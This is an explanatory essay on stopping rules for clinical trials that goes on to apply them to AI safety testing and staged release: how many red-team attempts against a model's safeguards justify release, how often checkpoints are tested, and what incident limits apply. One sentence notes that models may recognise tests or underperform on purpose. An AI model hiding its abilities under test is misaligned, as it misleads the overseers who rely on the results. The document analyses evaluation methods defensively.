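The standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. For death rates in two equal groups, it is roughly √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the overall death rate and n is the number of patients in each group. Dividing the difference in death rates by the standard error gives z. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the standard error, so the same difference gives a z twice as large. If the drug has no effect, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, which is why 1.96 is the usual boundary for a single test.

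For five equally spaced looks, three common methods set these boundaries:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | about 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. For five looks, it is a z of 2.41. Chance produces a z beyond this in 1.6% of single tests, and at least once across the five looks in the intended 5% of trials.

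Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming made the boundary very strict at first and then relaxed it. At the first look, chance would produce a large enough z about once in 200,000 trials. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that their method instead holds constant z multiplied by the square root of the amount of information collected. The boundary at look k out of five is therefore 2.04 × √(5/k). In a trial that counts deaths, the drug group needs roughly the same lead at every look. If it needs a lead of 29 deaths at the last look, it also needs about 29 at the first, when so large a lead is very unlikely.

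The Haybittle-Peto method requires a z of about 3 at every look before the last, then applies nearly the ordinary standard at the last one. A useless drug has a 0.27% chance of crossing 3 at any one look, so the four early looks add at most 1.1 percentage points to the final 5%. Designers who want exactly 5% raise the last boundary slightly. The method is easy to explain and requires no special software.

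### One trial, two answers

In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 1,000 patients with a severe infection, give half of them a new drug, and count deaths after every 200 patients.

| Look | Patients per group | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 29 | 21 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 200 | 60 | 38 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 300 | 90 | 66 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 400 | 119 | 92 | 2.17 |
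| 5 | 500 | 150 | 119 | 2.21 |

At the second look, z is 2.56. The trial stops under Pocock's rule because z is above the boundary of 2.41, and the researchers announce that the drug cuts the death rate from 30% to 19%. Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, the boundary is still 3.23, so the trial continues. At the last look, z is 2.21, which is above the boundary of 2.04, and the researchers announce a cut from 30% to about 24%.

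Both teams conclude that the drug works, but each stopping rule has drawbacks. The O'Brien-Fleming team recruits another 600 patients, half of whom go without the drug. Of those 300, 90 die, compared with 81 of the 300 who receive it. The Pocock team stops before recruiting these patients, but it tells doctors that the drug saves 11 patients in 100, when the figure from the full trial is 6. It has also watched for side effects in only 200 people.

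Pocock's rule has another disadvantage when a trial doesn't stop early. Suppose 40 patients on the drug had died by the second look instead of 38, and every later count stayed the same. Then z would have been 2.31 at the second look, and the Pocock trial would have continued. It would have finished with a z of 2.21, below its boundary of 2.41, and the team would have had to report that the trial had not shown a benefit. The O'Brien-Fleming team would have reported success with the same 1,000 patients.

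To avoid missing real benefits in this way, a Pocock trial has to be larger. An ordinary trial with no interim looks might need 1,000 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a benefit of a certain size. With five looks, a Pocock trial would need a maximum of about 1,207 patients for the same chance, and an O'Brien-Fleming trial about 1,026. If the benefit really is that large, the Pocock trial will stop after about 685 patients on average and the O'Brien-Fleming trial after about 750. Pocock's rule therefore suits a team that cares most about finishing quickly when a drug works well, while O'Brien and Fleming's suits one that wants the final analysis to be almost as powerful as in a trial with no interim looks.

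*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulations of the same choice for online experiments, in which companies compare two versions of a product. Checking results early without correcting for it pushed the false-positive rate above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries kept the rate close to 5%. With one interim look, they raised the maximum number of people per group from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on the version of the rule.

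O'Brien and Fleming's rule seems to be the more popular. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) covers 91 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work. Of the 69 that had planned a stopping rule, 22 used O'Brien-Fleming, 8 Haybittle-Peto and 6 Pocock. The remaining 22 of the 91 trials had no planned rule.

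Statisticians disagree about how common group sequential trials are. *Rejoinder*, a 2026 reply to a critic who had called them ubiquitous, cites a 2016 review that found only 74 among 54,752 registered trials. Registry entries may not always mention the design, so the true number could be higher.

### Looks at unplanned times

The figures in the boundary table are for five equally spaced looks. Real trials are less regular, because patients may enrol slowly, the experts who review the data may be free only in certain weeks, and a safety scare may prompt an extra look.

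In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets published a method that does not require a fixed timetable. They treated the 5% false-positive risk as a budget. Before the trial begins, the designers choose a formula for how much of the budget the trial may have spent by the time it has collected any given share of its data. One common formula is

risk spent so far = 5% × t³

where t is the share of the data collected. In a trial that counts deaths, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned, whatever the calendar says.

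Suppose the first look comes when 40% of the data are in. The formula allows a total of 0.32% by then, which gives a boundary of about 2.95. The next look comes at 70%, when the total allowed is 1.72%. Subtracting the 0.32% already used leaves 1.40% for this look, and the boundary is about 2.42. The remaining 3.28% is left for the final analysis, with a boundary of about 2.02. Nobody had to know at the start when the looks would take place or how many there would be. Because the formula cubes the fraction of data collected, it allows very little early and behaves much like O'Brien and Fleming's rule. A formula that allowed the total to grow at a steady rate would behave more like Pocock's.

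The method requires that the results not influence the timing of the looks, a condition that is easy to break. If a team sees a z-score just short of the boundary and schedules another look for the following week, it again adds a chance of a false positive that the calculation left out.

Extending a trial because its results look promising causes a similar problem. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that the US drug regulator released for comment, warns that changing a trial's size in response to the estimated effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the final analysis ignores the change. The draft allows the timing of interim looks to change to fit the reviewers' meetings, provided that the designers planned a method that accounts for such changes.

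E20 comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common rules for testing medicines. It covers trials whose designers plan in advance how interim results may change the trial, including whether it continues. The ICH endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025. It did not finalise E20 at its June 2026 meeting. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements* (2026) lists a different document as the only final guideline adopted there. GMP Publishing's *ICH* names one final guideline from the next meeting, in November 2026, and it is about drug stability.

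Industry groups broadly welcomed the draft. RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20* quotes one group calling the lack of an international guideline a hurdle for research, and another complaining that many of the draft's considerations apply equally to ordinary trials. That complaint is fair, since a trial with no interim looks can also have too few patients or a badly chosen outcome.

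### Stopping because success is unlikely

A trial can also stop for futility, meaning it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. Stopping early saves money and frees patients to try other treatments.

The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the trial will succeed given the results so far. Suppose instead that by the infection trial's third look, 84 of 300 patients had died without the drug and 78 of 300 with it. That gives a z of 0.55, and under O'Brien and Fleming's rule the trial needs 2.04 at the end. The designers had hoped the drug would cut the death rate from 30% to 21%, which would give a final z of 3.27 on average.

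With a share t of the data collected, the expected final value is

expected final z = z√t + θ(1 − t)

where θ is the average final z for the effect that one assumes. Three fifths of the data are in, so if the drug works as well as the designers hoped, the expected value is

0.55 × √0.6 + 3.27 × 0.4 = 1.73

The patients still to come could move the result up or down, with a standard deviation of √(1 − t), or 0.63. The trial needs to finish 0.31 above the expected value, which is about half a standard deviation, and the chance of that is 31%. (This leaves out the fourth look, which makes little difference.)

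But the drug has not worked as well so far as the designers hoped. If the remaining patients follow the trend of the first 600, the expected final z is 0.71 and the conditional power falls to 2%. If the drug does nothing for the remaining patients, the conditional power is 0.5%. A rule that stops the trial when conditional power is below 20% would therefore continue it under the hoped-for effect and end it under either of the other two assumptions, so the rule has to specify which assumption to use. The hoped-for effect may now be too optimistic, while the trend so far could be bad luck.

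Futility rules sometimes stop trials that would have succeeded. Suppose a rule stops a trial when its chance of success, assuming the drug works as well as hoped, falls below 20%. If the drug does work that well, at least four in five of the stopped trials would have failed anyway. A trial that originally had a 10% chance of missing the benefit will therefore have at most a 12.5% chance, however often researchers check the data. But in the A/B testing simulations, futility stopping without a correction left the chance of detecting a real difference far below the intended 80%.

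Designers must also decide whether a futility rule is binding. Some trials of useless drugs seem hopeless at the third look, then recover by luck and cross the boundary for benefit at the end. A binding rule stops these trials at the third look, which prevents some false positives. The designers can then lower the boundary for benefit a little and still keep the total false-positive rate at 5%. But if the people in charge make exceptions to the rule, some of these trials will continue and produce false positives, and the rate will rise above 5%.

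With a non-binding futility rule, the designers calculate the boundary for benefit as if the futility rule did not exist. The trial can then continue past the futility limit without raising the false-positive rate above 5%. The FDA generally recommends non-binding rules because the decision to stop may depend on information outside the formula, such as how safe the drug looks. A drug that saves no more lives than the existing treatment might still be worth studying if its side effects were much milder.

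This flexibility lets a team continue a trial despite a futility rule, but not stop for benefit before reaching the boundary. A team that continues risks wasting time and money, but it still has to meet the full standard before it can claim that the drug works. Stopping early for benefit lowers that standard.

### Why harm needs less evidence

Many trials have a separate boundary for harm, which is usually easier to cross than the boundary for benefit. At the second look of the infection trial, O'Brien and Fleming's rule would require about 29 fewer deaths in the drug group to stop for benefit. If the designers used the same boundary for harm, the trial would continue until the drug group had about 29 extra deaths. With a harm boundary of −1.96, it would stop after about 17 extra deaths.

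Stopping for benefit requires stronger evidence than stopping for harm, partly because the result has to convince other doctors. It may change the treatment of many thousands of people, and doctors who doubt it will ask for another trial, which may by then be hard to run. The FDA says that stopping for benefit usually requires a large effect as well as strong statistical evidence, and enough patients and follow-up to judge safety. To stop for harm, researchers mainly have to decide that they can no longer justify giving the drug to the next patient, even if they haven't proved that it is dangerous.

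The two errors also harm patients in different ways. If a trial mistakenly stops for benefit (a false go), future patients receive a drug that does not help them and may have side effects. If it mistakenly stops for harm (a false stop), they lose a drug that might have helped. Both errors matter, but patients who volunteered for the trial have a special claim not to be kept on a treatment that appears to be killing them.

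A harm boundary that is easy to cross raises the risk of a false stop. If the drug has no effect on deaths, a boundary of −1.96 at each of five looks will stop the trial about 7% of the time, half of the 14% for differences in either direction. As with Model M's stop criteria, each extra kind of harm that can stop the trial adds to this risk, so researchers might reserve the automatic boundary for deaths and other grave outcomes. However, a loose harm boundary does not make a false claim of benefit more likely, so the designers don't need to count it toward the 5% limit on false positives.

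### What early stopping does to the estimate

The boundaries control how often a trial finds a benefit that does not exist, but they do not make the estimated size of the benefit accurate. At the second look of the infection trial, the standard error is more than 4 percentage points, so the drug has to appear to cut the death rate by more than 10 points to cross Pocock's boundary. Every trial that stops there will therefore report a benefit of more than 10 points, even if the true benefit is 6 points.

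Under O'Brien and Fleming's stricter boundary, a trial is less likely to stop at the second look, but one that does will overestimate the benefit even more, because stopping there requires an apparent benefit of about 14 points. If the true benefit is 6 points, a trial has about a 15% chance of being above Pocock's boundary at that look and about a 3% chance of being above O'Brien and Fleming's.

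Bassler and colleagues measured the exaggeration in real trials by comparing their 91 stopped trials with 424 that addressed the same 63 questions and did not stop early. For each question, they compared the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If a treatment reduced deaths by 20% in the completed trials, it would typically show a 43% reduction in the stopped trials.

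For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the completed trials showed no significant benefit. Some of those treatments may have worked, since a non-significant result does not prove that a treatment has no effect, but doctors who had read only the stopped trial would have been much too confident.

The exaggeration depended heavily on how many deaths or other outcomes the trial had recorded when it stopped.

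| Outcomes recorded in the stopped trial | Relative risk compared with completed trials |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 times |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 times |
| More than 500 | 0.88 times |

A formal stopping rule made no clear difference once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of outcomes. They therefore recommended rules that require a large number of outcomes before a trial may stop for benefit. They also warned that results from trials stopped for harm are just as prone to exaggeration, so a drug that looks disastrous early in a trial may be only somewhat dangerous.

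Other statisticians thought the problem was smaller. Edward Korn and colleagues reviewed cancer trials that had stopped or released their results early, and found that the results seldom changed much with further follow-up. In a simulation, Boris Freidlin and Korn found that early stopping makes little difference to the estimate if the true effect is large. Steven Goodman added that nobody knows the true effect in a particular trial, so stopping early does not show that its estimate is wrong.

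Bassler and colleagues accepted Goodman's point but replied that nobody knows the estimate is right, either. They also objected that the cancer review and the simulation did not cover treatments with little or no effect, where exaggeration matters most. Three years later, *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (Bassler, Montori and colleagues, 2013) again concluded that stopped trials overestimate effects on average, sometimes by a lot.

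Comparing stopped trials with completed ones may exaggerate the gap between them. If ten teams test the same drug, the trials with lucky early results stop, and those that finish have had worse luck than average, so the completed trials alone underestimate the drug's effect. When Bassler and colleagues compared the stopped trials with all the trials, including the stopped ones, the ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.85, and the number of questions without a significant benefit fell from 39 to 16. This understates the gap, because each stopped trial is compared partly with itself. Also, only 55 of the 424 completed trials reported a stopping rule, so most of them probably finished because nobody had planned to stop them, regardless of their early results. The typical exaggeration is probably between the two figures, which is still large.

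The proposed remedy, waiting for a "large number of outcomes" before stopping, is harder to accept than the finding. Suppose that number is 500. The infection trial had recorded only 98 deaths when Pocock's rule would have stopped it, and 269 by the end. To reach 500, it would need about 1,860 patients, nearly twice as many as planned, and half of them would go without a drug that seemed to save lives. If the drug were very effective, a more precise estimate would not justify withholding it from so many people.

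The value of the precision depends on the drug's other effects. If it has no serious side effects, doctors should use it whether it saves 11 patients in 100 or 6. But suppose it causes severe strokes in 8 patients in 100, and doctors consider such a stroke as bad as a death. The drug then appears to do more good than harm at the second look, when the estimate is 11 lives saved, but appears harmful on balance at the end, when the estimate is 6. A team that expects benefits and harms to be this close should wait for more data than the boundary requires.

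Correcting the estimate is also an easier remedy than waiting. The FDA asks trial designers to plan methods that reduce or remove the bias from early stopping, and notes that such methods exist for group sequential trials. It also wants companies to report two results, one from the interim look and one that adds the data that came in while researchers were checking and analysing the interim data. If the benefit is noticeably smaller in the second result, the company has to look for an explanation.

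## Applying stopping rules to model tests and staged releases

Much of the logic of stopping a trial also applies to testing an AI model. The company should set its stopping rule in advance, require stronger evidence the more often it checks the results, and stop sooner when the results suggest harm. But a model test lacks much of what makes a trial's numbers trustworthy.

A drug trial compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't, over the same months, so a bad flu season affects both groups. Tests of Model M's safeguards usually have no comparison model. Testers measure Model M's bypass rate, the share of attacks that get past the safeguards, and compare it with a chosen limit. If the testers are tired or inexperienced, the bypass rate falls and the model looks safer.

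The attacks are not a random sample of real misuse either. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those to compare them with.

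A model's score also depends on elicitation, meaning how hard testers work to draw out its abilities, whereas a statistician's effort doesn't affect whether a patient in a clinical trial survives. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will later have.

### Assuming that the model is dangerous

The biggest difference is in what the company has to show. Most drug trials start from the null hypothesis that the drug has no effect, and researchers keep that assumption until the data contradict it. Suppose the company behind Model M started from the null hypothesis that the model is harmless. Its testers attack the model 20 times and fail each time. They have found no evidence against harmlessness, so the company releases the model. But even if one attack in 20 succeeded on average, 20 attacks in a row would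 fail more than a third of the time. Under this null hypothesis, testing less makes the company more likely to release the model.

The alternative is to assume that the model is dangerous, for example that its bypass rate is 1% or more. The company then releases the model only if the test results would be very unlikely under that assumption. A small test can no longer lead to release, because a model with a 1% bypass rate could easily get through it without a single bypass.

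| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest bypass rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If n attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three". That limit never reaches zero, so the company has to say what success rate it would tolerate.

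Medical researchers reverse the burden of proof in a similar way when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the old one and only needs to be nearly as good. In a non-inferiority trial, they choose in advance how much worse the new treatment may be, assume it is worse than that, and try to disprove the assumption. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) gives an example with a margin of 10%. A treatment that appears 3% worse, with a confidence interval from 15% worse to 9% better, does not qualify because it could be 15% worse. It would qualify if the interval ran from 7% worse to 1% better.

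Schumi and Wittes (2011) warn in *Through the looking glass* that these trials "tend to reward the careless". If investigators mix up the two groups, the treatments will look alike and the new one will pass. Likewise, testers who make little effort to get Model M to hack will conclude that it is bad at hacking. Kaur proposes a positive control, in which testers try the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If they can't elicit the ability from that model, their failure with Model M is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Companies often build such reference models, but Kaur finds that almost none report how often testers succeed with them.

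Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, treat an audit as a test of two opposing hypotheses. The "model's null" is that the system performs adequately on every sizeable type of input, and a single weak spot is enough to reject it. The "auditor's null" is that this particular auditor's search will eventually find a weak spot. The system passes when the results make the auditor's null implausible. Because that hypothesis concerns only one auditor's search, passing shows that the system is robust in general only if that auditor would have found any weakness that existed.

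Companies use tests to argue that a model is not dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes matching each capability threshold to a test score, so that a low score supports the claim that misuse is implausible and the model needs no safeguards. This argument depends on tests that can rule out the dangerous capability, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests at the time were generally not good enough to do so.

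The 95% standard is only a convention, and Kaur prefers to derive it from the losses on each side and from what the company believed beforehand. Model M's break-even probability of disaster is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If the company starts from a 2% chance of disaster, it can release after a result that is about half as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. If it starts from 50%, the result has to be 99 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one.

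Assuming a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise can also hold back a perfectly safe model. For very rare failures, no company can make enough attempts to meet the standard. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000, for example, takes about 300,000 attempts without a success. Kaur concludes that for such harms companies should stop asking for larger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

### Three hundred attempts

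According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an AI agent needs, and developers set acceptable failure rates project by project. The criterion for Model M is 300 attempts without a harmful result. A model with a 1% bypass rate would meet it 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), hence the 95% confidence. The same calculation gives the chance of passing for other bypass rates.

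| True bypass rate | Model M passes | Company refuses release |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 3% |

Even if a model's bypass rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, the company will refuse to release it 26% of the time, because one successful attack in 300 attempts is enough to block release.

The company can reduce these false stops by running more attempts and allowing a small number of successful bypasses. If it makes 473 attempts and accepts at most one success, a model with a 1% bypass rate still passes only 5% of the time, but the chance of refusing a model with a 0.1% rate falls to 8%. With 628 attempts and at most two successes, the chance of refusing the 0.1% model falls below 3%. Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on what an attempt costs compared with a delay. The company should still repair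 any hole that the testers find, even if the model passes.

It has to choose one of these rules before testing starts. If it plans 300 attempts but extends the test to 473 after seeing one successful bypass, a model with a 1% bypass rate gets a second opportunity to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.5%.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested or perform below their true ability, and a pass is then weaker evidence of safety than these figures suggest.

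### From a bypass rate to a chance of disaster

A 1% bypass rate is not a 1% chance of disaster. Most successful bypasses would lead to nothing terrible, because the criminals also need the model to supply what they were missing and the defenders to fail. On the other hand, criminals can try more than once. Model M's probability of disaster was

p = 0.045s + 0.005

where s is the chance that a criminal group gets past the safeguards at all, and the 0.005 covers theft of the weights. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, s depends on how many attempts the group makes.

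| Attempts by the group | Chance of getting through (s) | Chance of disaster (p) | Expected value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | gain of 46 units |
| 11 | 10% | 0.97% | gain of 3 units |
| 50 | 39% | 2.3% | loss of 128 units |
| 100 | 63% | 3.4% | loss of 235 units |

A twelfth attempt would take p past the break-even point. Since a patient criminal group could easily make a hundred attempts, passing the 300-attempt test does not justify release. To keep p below the break-even point against a hundred attempts, the bypass rate would have to be below about 0.12%, and showing that would take roughly 2,500 test attempts without a success.

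Even this is optimistic, because it treats attempts as independent. Attackers learn from each failure, so their fiftieth attempt is probably better than their first. Once they find a method that works, they can sell it to others and keep using it until the company notices.

The testers' own attempts may not be independent either. Suppose their 300 attacks are really 30 ideas with ten variations each. If one variation fails, the other nine are more likely to fail too, so they provide less new information than nine fresh ideas would. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by

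1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of variations per idea and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts are worth about 158, and the upper limit on the bypass rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

Trials are harder to count when testers adapt. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Each trial then takes longer, but it is a much closer match to what a criminal group does. Model M's safeguards have to stop at least eight out of nine groups. If 26 campaigns all fail, the company can be 95% confident that the safeguards meet this requirement, since (8/9)²⁶ is just under 5%. Each campaign would need a new team that hasn't seen the others' notes.

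This calculation assumes that the testers are as good as the criminals. The company can again check this roughly by planting faults in a copy of Model M. If the teams break in only half as often as a criminal group would, the company needs 53 failed campaigns instead of 26. No one knows exactly how often a criminal group would succeed. A few dozen teams working for two weeks each may also still miss what thousands of attackers find in a year.

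Another approach is to measure how much effort it takes to beat a safeguard, instead of whether testers succeed. A safeguard that everyone can eventually beat might still be good enough if beating it takes longer than doing the work without the model. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) record how long each tester takes to get harmful requests answered, adding time for every account the company would have banned. They then estimate how many amateurs would spend that long, and how much the model would raise their chance of causing large-scale harm. The final step relies on expert guesses, but it connects the test to the risk estimate the decision depends on.

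A failure that is rare per query can still happen often if a model handles enough queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when none had appeared, and used the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts. When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to help find problems before users do, but not for a decision that depends on whether p is 0.5% or 2%. The method also assumes that attackers don't adapt.

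### Repairs, checkpoints and second chances

If testers get a harmful result from Model M, the company can repair the fault under the criterion and test again with 300 new attempts. This creates the same problem as repeated looks at a trial's data. Suppose the repairs fix individual faults but leave the bypass rate at 1%. Model M then has a 5% chance of passing each round, which gives it a 22% chance of passing at least once in five rounds and a 40% chance in ten.

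One solution is to divide the 5% between rounds of testing, as trial designers do. The company could allow a 2.5% chance of a wrong pass in the first round, half of that in the second, and so on. The first round would need 368 attempts without a successful bypass, the second 437 and the third 505. Each round needs about 69 more attempts than the one before, and the total chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% bypass rate stays below 5% however many rounds there are. The longer tests also give engineers a reason to look for the cause of a failure before asking for another round.

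Newer methods let testers check results after every attempt. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes how to convert any fixed-size test into one that testers can check continually, by predicting what the full test would conclude. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses when testers can stop looking for new kinds of failure. The more often a biologist still sees new species in a forest, the more species probably remain unseen, and the same reasoning applies to failures found in testing.

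Li and colleagues turn this idea into a game in which an imaginary gambler bets that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure has fallen below some limit. The gambler gains a little from every session without a new kind of failure, loses when one appears, and becomes rich only if the chance is probably below the limit. Because the method assumes that the risk is too high until shown otherwise, stopping early never counts in the model's favour. In a trial on real records of AI coding agents, with 538 kinds of failure, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind. Letting an AI judge do most of the labelling cut the number of carefully checked labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

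That is a lot of testing for a modest guarantee, and the method counts a harmless new bug the same as a catastrophic one. It also requires testers to know how their tasks differ from real use, but they can't know how future criminals will use the model.

Tests during training raise a different problem because the model changes between tests. Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Each checkpoint is slightly different, whereas each look in a drug trial adds to the data on the same drug. A hundred failed attacks on each of ten checkpoints are therefore not equivalent to a thousand on the last one, which may have learned something new since the ninth.

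Frequent testing can also cause false stops. If a test wrongly flags a safe checkpoint 5% of the time, 20 checkpoints have up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The company could pause after a flag and repeat the test with new tasks, continuing only if the second result is clean. If the two results are independent, the chance of a false stop over the whole run falls to about 5%. But requiring two flags means that a test that catches 80% of dangerous checkpoints stops only 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8), though the company can test again at the next checkpoint. The company might accept this lower detection rate during a training run, which it can still halt later, but not for a release.

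A company can also go wrong by testing several checkpoints and releasing whichever one passes. If ten checkpoints each have a 1% bypass rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the 300-attempt test. The company should choose the checkpoint first and then test it with fresh attempts.

When a company tests a model for several dangers, the error rates depend on how it combines the tests. If Model M has to pass all of them, adding tests doesn't make a false go more likely, so the company doesn't need the kind of correction that trials use for multiple outcomes. False stops become more likely, as they do with extra stop criteria. If a sound model has a 26% chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 78% chance of failing at least one.

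### A release in four stages

A staged release can provide evidence that no laboratory test can, because it involves real users and real criminals. Suppose the company opens Model M to four successively larger groups. At the end of each stage, it counts the incidents in which someone used the model to break into a computer system but did limited damage. Each stage covers the same number of conversations, so the larger groups finish sooner. At a tolerable rate, the company expects four incidents per stage. It will halt the release if any stage has nine or more.

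If incidents are independent, the chance of nine or more when the company expects four is 2.1%. Over four looks, the chance of a false stop is

1 − 0.979⁴ ≈ 8%

If the true rate is twice as high, each stage has a 41% chance of reaching nine, and the chance of catching the problem by the fourth look is

1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 88%

Changing the limit shifts the balance between the two errors.

| Incidents in a stage that halt the release | False stop at the expected rate | Doubled rate caught |
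|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37% | 99% |
| 8 | 19% | 96% |
| 9 | 8% | 88% |
| 10 | 3% | 74% |

With a limit of eight, the company would halt a sound release about one time in five. That rate may be acceptable if a halt means a week's investigation, but not if it means hospitals lose a tool they rely on.

The rule can miss an excess of incidents that is spread across stages. If every stage had eight incidents, the company would never stop, although the total would be 32 instead of the expected 16. Chance alone would produce a total that high only about once in 3,600 releases. The company can add a second limit of 28 incidents in total, which raises the chance of a false stop by less than half a percentage point.

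Vaccine regulators and researchers use a more systematic method that compares the total so far with the expected total at every look. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, they calculate the limit before monitoring begins, from the number of looks and the number of cases expected at each. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly looks that also allow for late reports. If a quarter of Model M's incidents come to light too late for the company to count them, its chance of catching a doubled rate falls from 88% to 48%. Lowering the limit to seven raises that chance to 86%, but with a 13% risk of a false stop.

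The expected number is uncertain. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* treats comparison with past rates as a quick screening method, because the past and current periods may differ in other ways. For Model M, better reporting alone could double the recorded incidents, and the company would then have an 88% chance of halting a release that was no more dangerous than expected.

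Developers can instead try to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to predict the rate of each kind of misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast. The first stage of Model M's release should therefore be small enough for the company to survive a badly wrong forecast.

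Fewer than nine incidents do not show that the model is safe, for the same reason that 20 failed attacks do not. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* describes a trial that looked for a rare bowel obstruction in infants and used two rules to deal with this problem. Throughout the trial, the number of cases in the vaccine group had to stay below a preset unsafe level compared with the placebo group. At the end, the researchers also had to show with 95% confidence that the vaccine did not increase the risk more than tenfold.

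The company could apply both kinds of rule to Model M. It makes sense to watch for harm at every stage but require proof of safety only once there is enough data to provide it. To rule out double the expected incident rate with 95% confidence after one stage, the company would need to see three incidents or fewer, and a model at the expected rate would meet that limit only 43% of the time. After all four stages, the limit would be 22 incidents, and the same model would meet it 94% of the time.

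Stopping rules don't protect against a disaster that comes without smaller incidents first. If the release has a 2% chance of causing one catastrophic attack, the company will most likely find no incidents each time it checks. If the attack happens, even a rule that halts the release after one incident would act too late. Simulation probably wouldn't reveal such a danger beforehand either. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it does is about 10%.

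A small first stage can still reduce the danger if the company chooses its users carefully enough to keep out criminal groups. That protection ends when access widens, so the company has to settle whether p is below 1% before it opens Model M to everyone.

### Warning levels

A company that acts only when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability will usually act too late. Tests may underestimate the model, the model may improve before the next test, and safeguards take time to build. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a safety margin to cover such uncertainties, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks often leave it out.

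The size of the margin can come from a simple calculation. Suppose the company is training Model M's successor and has decided that it must not go further without stronger security once the model can break into 40% of a set of practice networks. The score can rise by up to 5 percentage points between checkpoints. On earlier models, better tools later added up to 10 points. With 200 practice networks, chance could make the score about 5 points too low. The warning level is then

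40% − 5 − 10 − 5 = 20%

Reaching 20% should start a review and more thorough testing, while reaching 40% stops the run. Reaching 20% does not mean that the model is dangerous, and halting there would be a false stop whenever the model was as weak as it looked.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues use time as the buffer. Their hypothetical developer needs a month to notice and fix a new risk, so it forecasts the risk a month ahead and acts if the forecast reaches the threshold. The month is a placeholder. A company that has never practised withdrawing a model doesn't know how long that would take, and should find out before relying on the figure.

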